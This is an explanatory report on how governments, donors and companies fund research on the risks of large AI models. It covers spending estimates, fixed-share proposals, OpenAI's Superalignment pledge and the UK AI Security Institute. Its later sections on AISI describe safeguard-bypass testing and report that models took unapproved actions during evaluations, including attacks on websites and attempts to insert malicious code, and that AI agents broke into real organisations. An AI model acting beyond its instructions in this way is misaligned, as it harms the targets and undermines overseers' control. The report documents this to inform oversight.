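# Public funding of research on the risks of large AI models, and what governments, scientists and companies each contribute

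## What research on large-model risk covers and why governments pay for it

A large model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of data with a great deal of computing power, which people can use for many different tasks. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Risk research, or safety research, aims to find, measure or reduce the harm that such models could do. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, do some of this research themselves. Charitable donors fund some of it, and since 2023 several governments have also supported it with grants, laboratories and shared programmes.

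The harms range from minor ones, such as a shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy, to very large ones. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI that people misuse or allow to act with a high degree of autonomy, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

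Most of the research falls under five headings:

- **Evaluation** tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually before or soon after release. A tester might put a model inside a sealed copy of an office network and count the machines it manages to break into. Testing has a built-in limit, which Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, points out: it can reveal failures, but it cannot prove that no serious one remains.
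- **Alignment** means getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
- **Interpretability** looks inside the model. A researcher might search for the internal activity that accompanies a false statement, then suppress it and see what changes.
- **Misuse protection** keeps a model from helping people who want to do harm, for example with a filter that blocks requests for help in growing a dangerous virus.
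- **Research on effects on society** follows what happens once people use the models. Anthropic's economic index, which gathers data on how people use Claude across the economy, is a case of this.

Safety research overlaps with product development. Developers work hard to stop models from confidently stating falsehoods, a fault known as hallucination. Reducing it makes models both safer and easier to sell. Whether this reliability work counts as safety research affects the argument about who should pay, as well as estimates of current spending.

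### Why a company may pay for too little

In a hypothetical case, a $10 million study reduces the expected damage from a model by $100 million. Only $5 million of that damage would have fallen on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. The study is well worth funding for society as a whole, but a developer that considers only its own finances would turn it down.

This happens for three reasons. The developer pays the whole cost, pays before it knows whether the work will succeed, and has to pay for computing power as well as salaries. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models extra computing for safety as having to come from either customers or research on making models more capable.

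When a developer publishes a method for making models safer, its competitors can apply it without having paid for the failed attempts that came before it. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that goes to someone who didn't pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that spillovers are more common for intangible things such as algorithms than for other assets. The developer could keep the method secret, but then its rivals' models would stay as dangerous as they were.

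Much of the harm that safety research prevents would have fallen on people who never bought anything from the company that made the model, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. This makes the research close to a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and private buyers tend to pay for too little of such goods.

The argument applies to some kinds of safety research more than others. Trout distinguishes small improvements to established techniques from exploratory work that may need scientific breakthroughs. Companies have pursued the small improvements extensively because their products depend on them. He expects the shortage to be in exploratory work, especially in work on rare catastrophes.

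Competition makes matters worse. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to unilaterally hold back a new model that it did not yet know how to make safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. However, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Companies do spend money and time on safety. Under the public-good argument they will still spend too little, but this is harder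 to show because nobody knows the right amount.

### Do customers, insurers and courts already reward safety?

Many economists would object that companies have good reasons to make safe products without public money. Customers leave after bad experiences, insurers charge careless firms more, and courts award damages.

The objection is largely right for frequent, modest accidents, and Trout accepts it. A developer that solved hallucination would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so developers already have a strong reason to work on it. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, although insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to their contracts. Public funding for this sort of work would risk paying companies for what they would have done anyway.

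Pressure from customers, insurers and courts is weaker for rare disasters. Customers cannot compare how likely two models are to cause an event that has never happened. Insurers' standard policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Courts act only after the damage is done, and they cannot collect more than a company owns.

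Trout judged in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI start-ups. Mowshowitz has since reported that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so at least one of them could pay. But Trout did not think the ability to pay was the main problem. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times, because they are driven by the race for the market.

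Reputation also influences developers unevenly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The institute is an advocacy group, and it assembled the reviewers. Their grades are judgements and do not measure accidents, but they suggest that developers can stay in business with very different levels of care.

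Nuclear power offers a precedent for an industry whose companies share one reputation. From 1975 US law made all plant operators liable for part of the cost of a major accident at any plant, but it collected the money only after an accident. Operators set up an effective body to police one another, and a jointly owned insurer, only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had damaged them all. Trout draws on this history to propose compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier AI developers, ideally through a jointly owned insurer that would also pay for safety research. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea. Even so, he calls public grants essential, and he does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they cover.

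His proposal shows that there are remedies other than public spending. When outsiders bear the harm, a government can make developers liable or set rules, and the developers then pay for the research themselves. Liability helps much less when the problem is that rivals copy the results, and a grant or a joint research programme fits better.

Donors fill part of the gap. But in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) found in September that the next wave of donations depended on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to the field if those companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that other big donors also hold much of their wealth in AI. Private funding for safety could therefore shrink if the industry does badly. In China such funding hardly exists, which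 leaves the state to lead, as ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* explains.

### Ways to pay

Governments can fund research in several ways, some of which companies and donors also use. The methods differ mainly in who chooses the research questions and who owns the results. The table shows the usual terms of each, though individual programmes may differ.

| Instrument | How it works | Who chooses the questions | Who usually owns the results |
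|---|---|---|---|
| Open grant | A funder invites proposals and pays for those its reviewers rate best | The funder sets the theme; researchers propose the questions | The researchers' university or institute |
| State laboratory | A government employs the researchers | The laboratory's leaders, within a remit from ministers | The government, which can keep dangerous findings secret |
| Contract or tender | An agency describes a job and bidders compete for it | The agency | The contract decides; the agency normally gets at least the right to use them |
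| Prize | A funder names a goal and pays whoever reaches it | The funder sets the goal; entrants choose the method | Usually the entrant, under the contest's rules |
| Computing time | A computing centre gives researchers free hours on its machines | Researchers propose; the centre selects | The researchers |
| Model credits | A company gives researchers free use of its models | Researchers, within the company's terms of use | The researchers own their findings; the company keeps the model |

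Exploratory work suits open grants, because a funder can hardly specify a breakthrough in advance. Testing an unreleased model requires staff whom the developer trusts with secrets, which favours a state laboratory or a tightly written contract. Prizes pay only for success, so entrants need other income while they work. Computing time and credits do not cover salaries. Credits can also create a conflict of interest, because a researcher may depend on a company for free access while studying faults in its product.

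### How to read a funding figure

Headline amounts for safety research are seldom directly comparable, mainly because they cover different periods. The Indian Express cites a New York Times count of up to $807 billion in agreements that Anthropic has made for computing power, chips and data centres. That sum is promised over about a decade, and part of it is conditional, so it is not directly comparable with money spent on a one-year research grant. Anthropic's actual computing and infrastructure expenses in the first six months of 2026 were $8.95 billion.

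Promises are common in safety funding as well. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported "funding commitments" it had secured in 2025. A commitment can pay out over several years. The same dollars may also appear in the donors' totals, so adding donors' and recipients' totals together can count them twice.

The dollar value of donated credits also needs correcting. A company that gives away $1 million of model use usually values it at the price it charges customers, but the computing may cost the company much less. To a researcher, the credits are worth what she would otherwise have paid for access, which may be nothing if she would have used a free model.

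Funding announcements can combine new money with earlier donations. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced "an additional $20 million" for Public First Action, an organisation that educates the public about AI and works on policy, and gave its total support as $40 million, including a donation from February. Adding the February donation to that total would count it twice and give $60 million. None of the money was for research, though it could easily end up in a list of "AI safety" donations.

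### Estimates of total spending

Recent estimates of charitable funding alone for 2025 differ by more than a factor of two. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a scenario model posted on an online forum, starts from $220 million for "strict" AI safety. The main donors' 2025 giving, taken partly from their own reports and partly from outside guesses, adds up to about $550 million. This larger sum includes broader grant programmes and counts some money twice when one fund passes it to another. The same donors' plans and projections for 2026 total roughly $1.8 billion, but that figure is based on announcements and on doubling half-year results.

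Company staff are the largest omission. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed in March that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, each costing $600,000 a year in salary and overheads, the total is $180 million, and including it would almost double the strict figure for 2025. Both inputs are rough, and the total excludes the computing power these staff use for experiments.

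Including general reliability research changes the total just as much. A 2023 estimate of university spending ranged from $220,000 a year, counting only academics close to the donors' own networks, to $64 million, counting a wider circle. Those amounts are out of date, but deciding what to count is still a problem, and start-ups have made it harder. Safe Superintelligence, whose stated single goal is a safe system more capable than humans, has raised a reported $8 billion, according to Singh. That is about 36 times the strict 2025 figure, and it funds work to make AI more capable as well as safer.

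By any of these counts, this funding is small compared with the industry's spending. The strict figure for 2025 equals about four and a half days of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, considers total funding still too low, though it wrote this in an appeal to other donors. Lack of money may not remain the field's main constraint. In PierreChuzeville's base case, which he presents as a scenario rather than a forecast, $6.84 billion a year becomes available by 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year. A little over half of the money would come from Anthropic's founders and the rest from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, as their holdings become easier to turn into cash.

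## Proposals to reserve a fixed share of AI spending for safety

Because safety funding is so small next to the industry's spending, several scientists have proposed that developers set aside a fixed percentage of their AI spending for safety research. The amount would then grow as the industry grew. American funders of genome research have long reserved such a share for ethical and social questions. The proposals for AI range from 10% to a third, but the sums also depend heavily on which spending the percentage applies to.

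### Who would pay, and a share of what

The proposal to reserve a third of AI R&D spending for safety dates from October 2023, when Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In a statement included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" on safety, and asked government agencies to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profits "in at least the same proportion".

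Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind today's models, made almost the same request with 23 other researchers in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The researchers wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to spending on making models more capable. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Their broad list of work to fund includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias and building defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

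Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, suggested at a forum in Beijing in March 2024 that developers put a lower share, 10% of their funds, into studying risk, according to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. Yicai paraphrased this part of his speech, so it is unclear whether "funds" meant research budgets or all spending. Zhang had also backed the higher figure. He co-wrote the *Science* paper, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, lists him as a co-author of the Ditchley statement.

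Another Chinese computer scientist, Zhang Hongjiang, has argued for 10% or 15% by comparison with nuclear power. In a discussion that ChinaTalk translated, he recalled hearing at a closed meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. The number is hearsay. Even if it is right, the comparison is imperfect, because a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator before it can switch a plant on, so the industry spends whatever it takes to get a licence rather than a set percentage.

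These proposals all reserve a share of money. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead proposes reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety research that outsiders can see, and a second share for customers. The choice between money and computing power reflects a disagreement about what the research needs. Bengio and colleagues think that the open problems in safety, unlike those in capability, cannot be solved simply by using more computing power and bigger models. That would be a reason to reserve money, which can also pay for people. OpenAI took nearly the opposite view in 2023, when it planned to automate alignment research and then run it on a very large scale.

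Under all of these proposals, the developer would keep the money and choose the research. That would help with underspending, but the developer could still neglect questions whose answers mostly benefit others. A tax paid into a public fund would let someone else choose the research. Charles Jones, an economist who has calculated how much it would be worth spending to reduce AI risk, raises the possibility of a tax on AI chips.

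### How much the base matters

The broadcaster CNA reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the year before. Ten per cent of that is more than $1.2 billion, and a third is more than $4 billion. Even the smaller amount exceeds the package of roughly $800 million that the British government announced that month, aimed mostly at health and security threats from AI.

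Applying the percentages to other kinds of spending gives very different amounts. The table applies both percentages to figures from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by The Indian Express and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last row uses the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had planned for 2026, according to the Financial Times' count after the companies' first-quarter results.

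| Base | Period | Amount | 10% | One third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | First half of 2026 | $5.93 billion | $0.59 billion | $1.98 billion |
| All of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $0.90 billion | $2.98 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $1.63 billion | $5.43 billion |
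| Anthropic's operating expenses | 2025 | Over $12 billion | Over $1.2 billion | Over $4 billion |
| Planned capital spending of four technology firms | 2026 | About $725 billion | $72.5 billion | About $242 billion |

The first row seems closest to what the scientists proposed, since both the Ditchley statement and the *Science* paper refer to research and development. That row leaves out researchers' pay, so the true base is larger. Capital spending is the least suitable base because it pays for data centres and chips, many of which the four firms rent out to customers. Ten percent of it would be about 330 times the strict estimate of charitable safety funding for 2025.

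The bases also grow at different rates. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its computing costs rose less than fourfold. A 10% share of revenue would have risen from $116 million to $1.63 billion in a year, and a 10% share of computing costs from $233 million to $895 million. Revenue also doesn't show whether a company can afford the payment. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, according to the Indian Express, and it would have more than tripled if the company had paid 10% of revenue on top of its existing costs.

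A developer could instead move resources from capability research to safety, and Gan's model can be used to estimate how much this would slow progress. In his starting scenario, a developer uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. Safety therefore gets 5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research. Raising it to a third of research, without changing the share for customers, would cut capability research from 50 points to about 37. Gan assumes that the pace of progress follows the square root of the computing power behind it, so progress at any given stage would be about 14% slower. His scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. With the larger safety share, the same formulas give a little under 20 months. If the square-root assumption is roughly right, the one-third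 demand would delay a developer by weeks or months. In a close race, that could still deter a company from doing it alone.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem ("compute" means computing power). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead the team. OpenAI expected other teams to contribute too, and described the new work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe.

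OpenAI's promise was ambiguous. "Secured to date" suggests a fixed amount of computing power, which OpenAI owned or had arranged by July 2023. But the South China Morning Post reported it at the time as a fifth of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include later purchases. It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years.

These readings of 20% lead to very different amounts. In a made-up example, a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles its supply every year, to 800 units in the fourth. A fifth of its four-year total is 300 units. A fifth of the original 100, supplied afresh each year, comes to 80. A fifth of the original 100 spread over the whole period is only 20 units, or 5 a year, which is less than 1% of the company's supply in the fourth year. The largest of these amounts is fifteen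 times the smallest.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its remaining members to other work. Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the company never delivered that share. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its total allocation never came close to 20%. The team received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Managers routinely refused the researchers' requests for extra capacity between budgets.

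One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never clearly defined how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The same source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Kahn's sources disagreed mainly about when the shortage began. Five said that it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman,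 and lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said that the team had been short of computing power from the start.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in their reply and said that safety work had to keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought the change might have merit but accepted that critics had good reason for doubt. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may well have more influence on it. But the change made the pledge harder to check, because OpenAI no longer had a separate team whose share could be measured.

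There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team did not get the resources it was promised. How much OpenAI spent on the problem as a whole is less clear, because the pledge allowed other teams' work to count. The pledge also runs until July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI could still say that most of the computing power was to come at the end of the four years. This makes the pledge hard to enforce, since OpenAI can describe it as unbroken three years after refusing its own researchers' requests.

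### What companies disclose about their safety spending

Anthropic published a more precise figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI took about 12%.

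The 6% is the company's own estimate for about one week. A large training run that week would lower the safety share even if safety researchers used as much computing power as usual, so a yearly average would be more informative. The estimate also excludes salaries, which matter a good deal in research that depends on scarce specialists.

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October allows a rough conversion into dollars. If the July week was typical, and if the company's research and development category covers the same computing as Tom's Hardware's $5.93 billion estimate for training, research and internal use, safety work used about $356 million of computing in the first half of 2026. That would exceed the strict estimate of $220 million in charitable funding for all of 2025. Anthropic would have to raise the share by about two thirds from its July level to reach the proposed 10%, and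 to more than five times that level to reach the proposed one third.

Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, with no separate item for safety. Anthropic also did not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company has some reason to play this down to investors, who may see safety work as lost profit, and some reason to play it up to the public. A safety spending figure calculated by one fixed method for both audiences would be more trustworthy.

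Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to check measures such as these. This would improve on self-reporting, provided the evaluators can question how the company classifies its work as well as how it adds up computing hours.

### Relabelling ordinary work

The hardest problem for any fixed share is deciding what counts as safety research. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on research and development, including $360 million on work that nearly everyone would call safety research. A new law requires it to spend a third of the total, or $2 billion, on safety. The developer might reach that figure without running any new experiments, by also counting what it already spends on engineers who reduce hallucinations, staff who protect its servers from hackers and people who rate its chatbot's answers.

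Much of this relabelling would be defensible, since the broad list in the *Science* paper would cover a lot of reliability work. Even research with a clear safety purpose can be hard to separate from research on capabilities. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and such a system would probably also be useful for making models more capable.

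Measuring the share in computing power instead of money would only partly solve the problem of verifying it. Gan cites research finding that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, so an inspector could check how much of a developer's computing goes to serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because both may involve training similar models on the same chips. A share of computing power would also need rules about chip quality, since an hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one.

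A developer could also raise its safety percentage without spending more on safety, by shrinking the total that the percentage is based on. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, customers and internal use. If a law set the safety share as a percentage of research, a company in that position could classify some training as product support. Basing the share on all computing power would remove this particular loophole.

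Supporters of fixed shares can answer that auditors already deal with similar disputes. Many countries give tax relief for research and development, and their tax authorities have to decide which projects qualify. For safety, a regulator could publish a list of eligible work, exclude anything a company would need to sell its product, and have outsiders inspect a sample of projects. The AI Futures Project's condition that the research be transparent would also help, because other scientists could judge whether published work was safety research, and rival developers could use the results. Some findings, such as a reliable way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, are too dangerous to publish, so part of the work would still need confidential review.

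Another option is to regulate how safe AI systems must be, without setting how much companies spend on safety. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a later statement from the same series of dialogues, scientists proposed that developers should have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. A company would then spend whatever the demonstration cost, as nuclear operators do. This works poorly where nobody yet knows how to demonstrate safety, and tests alone cannot do it. Such requirements would push developers to work out how to demonstrate the safety of their own models. They would do less for exploratory research that might help everyone in ten years, which is where the case for a fixed spending share is strongest.

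Relabelling also affects whether a fixed share is a sensible rule. One objection to such a rule is that nobody knows the right percentage. Gan tested what happens when a regulator commits to a constant share before learning how well safety research works, and he found that the commitment does little harm in most of the cases he tried. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, which is the kind of work a company would be most eager to count as safety spending.

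### How fast the field can absorb the money

Even if companies spend the money honestly, there may be too few qualified people to use it. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, the field can responsibly use $0.92 billion in 2028. Ten per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 would exceed that amount before any other developer had contributed. If several companies had to meet a large quota at once, they would probably bid up the salaries of the same few specialists and draw them away from universities and government institutes, so total spending on safety would rise much faster than the amount of research.

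The limit is less severe for computing power, because a team can run a larger experiment without hiring anyone. The Superalignment researchers kept asking for more computing power than they received, which suggests that safety researchers in at least one leading company could have used more than managers would give them.

When a field cannot absorb new money quickly, the usual remedy is to raise the spending target in steps. A developer that started at Anthropic's 6% and added four percentage points a year would reach 10% after one year and 34% after seven. This would give universities and companies time to train people, and auditors could correct the definitions while the sums were still small.

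Seven years may be too slow. In 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem its team was working on. Gan's model also favours spending early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger at every later stage. In his main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety work, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption he borrows from a worked example. He also measures safety effort in computing power, which a company can reassign much faster than it can train researchers. A phased target could therefore set a high share of computing power from the start and raise the share of the payroll more slowly.

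## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and ARIA

The British government employs its own researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test companies' models, often before public release. It also funds the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays outside scientists to look for mathematical proofs that a system is safe. Under a fixed-share rule, by contrast, developers would still do the research and choose its questions.

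### From taskforce to security institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, scientists and the public.

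DSIT argued that the state had to do some of this work itself. Companies ran most tests of the leading models, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secrets that only governments hold. For example, a tester has to know what good advice about a weapon looks like to judge whether a model's advice would help someone. DSIT also wanted the institute to take up research that companies and universities were neglecting.

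In February 2025 the Labour science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament in a writtenosition statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better matched the priorities its staff had always had, and that their work did not focus on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He understated the change, because in 2023 DSIT had listed effects on society, including biased outputs and harm to democracy, among the institute's first four testing priorities.

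Kyle kept the other three priorities, which were misuse, weak safeguards and loss of human control. He added a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also promised that AISI would test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

### How much money AISI has

The June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT (2025) published a plan for each financial year (April to March).

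| Announced | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | £66 million | 2025/26 | Planned budget |
| June 2025, with yearly detail in October | £240 million, or £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned budget |
| October 2026 | An additional £120 million | Not stated | Budget announcement |

Under the 2025 plan, AISI's budget would fall by 9% in April 2026 and then stay flat for four years while prices rose. DSIT said the money was enough to maintain current operations, and warned that it might move funds between years.

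The increase came on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but did not say over how many years. The same announcement included a £23 million increase over three years for a different body, the AI Economics Institute.

How much AISI's annual budget rises depends on the unstated period over which the government will spend the £120 million. If it spreads the money over the three financial years from April 2027, the last three years of the existing plan, the budget rises from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it spends it all in one year, the budget rises to £180 million and then falls back. Three years seems more likely, because a laboratory that hires permanent staff cannot easily use a one-year increase.

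Neither the Treasury nor DSIT gave staff numbers alongside these amounts, but we can roughly calculate how many people the budget could pay for. At the exchange rate CNA used in October 2026, £60 million is about $80 million. If each employee cost $600,000 a year, the figure assumed earlier for safety staff in companies, that would pay for about 134 people and leave nothing for computing or grants. To employ more people on this budget, AISI would have to pay them less than the companies do.

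By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic used $356 million of computing power for safety work in the first half of 2026, more than four times AISI's planned budget for a full year. AISI therefore has the most to offer where governments have an advantage, such as independent testing and work with classified information.

The extra money followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days later, the UK government announced a £600 million package, with about a fifth going to AISI. The biggest share went to biosecurity, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab that OpenAI and Anthropic will support with model credits.

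### How the institute tests a model

AISI is a directorate of DSIT, a government department, but it pays technical staff special rates because AI companies are trying to hire the same people. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

The testers measure dangerous abilities by setting the model tasks that a criminal or a hostile state might want done. They test safeguards by trying to get past the filters that should make the model refuse. They also check whether the model stays within its instructions when it has the chance to exceed them. In some tests the filters are off, which shows what the model could do if someone removed its protections.

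A test can easily underestimate a model if testers give it worse tools or less time than a determined attacker would. DSIT already wanted the institute to study this problem in 2023. A model that completes a simulated attack clearly has the ability to do so, but a failure may be due to a weak test. DSIT therefore ruled out having the institute declare any system safe.

AISI reports its findings to the developer, which can then fix problems before release. It publishes only some of them, because a full account of a weak safeguard would also help attackers. As a result, outsiders often cannot tell what the developer did about the unpublished findings.

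### Two rounds of tests and what followed

In spring 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across major operating systems, according to the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), given at a British cybersecurity conference. Human experts and automated tools had missed some of them for more than twenty years. AISI also tested the model, and ministers published a joint letter the week before the speech.

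The government later used this kind of ability to defend its own systems. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilot projects using advanced AI helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers decided in October to extend the work. AISI's contribution is hard to judge, because Anthropic had announced the model's abilities itself. But a company's claims about the power of its own product are also advertising, so a government needs someone it trusts to check them before it acts.

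In August 2026, AISI found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unrequested and unapproved actions during its evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, according to the Greek news site reporter.gr, in *ΗΠΑ*.

In October the government began to plan for incidents of this kind. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would help develop ways to contain AI agents that act outside their instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The Budget then provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate such incidents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* noted. By then AI agents had broken into real organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, so ministers would probably have acted even without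 AISI's findings. But AISI gave them staff who already knew how to study the problem.

### How AISI lost access to new models and regained it

AISI's access to new models is not guaranteed. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that the model was available only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

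Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American authorities test new models before AISI received them. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The news broke while the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. His government said AISI was still working closely with the United States and the companies.

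The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited talks with the White House, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

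A bigger budget or staff would not have solved the problem, because the leading models come mostly from American companies, and the American government can interrupt AISI's work by asking them to delay giving it access. Even a short delay matters, because a tester who receives a model a week before its launch can do much less than one who receives it two months before.

### A tester that cannot stop a release

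AISI has no power to block a model's release, however badly the model does in a test. DSIT decided in 2023 that the institute would not be a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions about release. In October 2026, Narayan could therefore only ask developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, criticised the October plans for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She told IT Pro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that even a duty to report serious incidents was only under consideration, and that it might apply to the operators of essential services harmed by an AI system rather than to the company that built the system.

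When he announced the plans, Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He cited planned changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In the September letter, De Zoete had said that the voluntary system has a practical advantage, because the trust AISI has built with companies lets it test models that represent advances across the industry.

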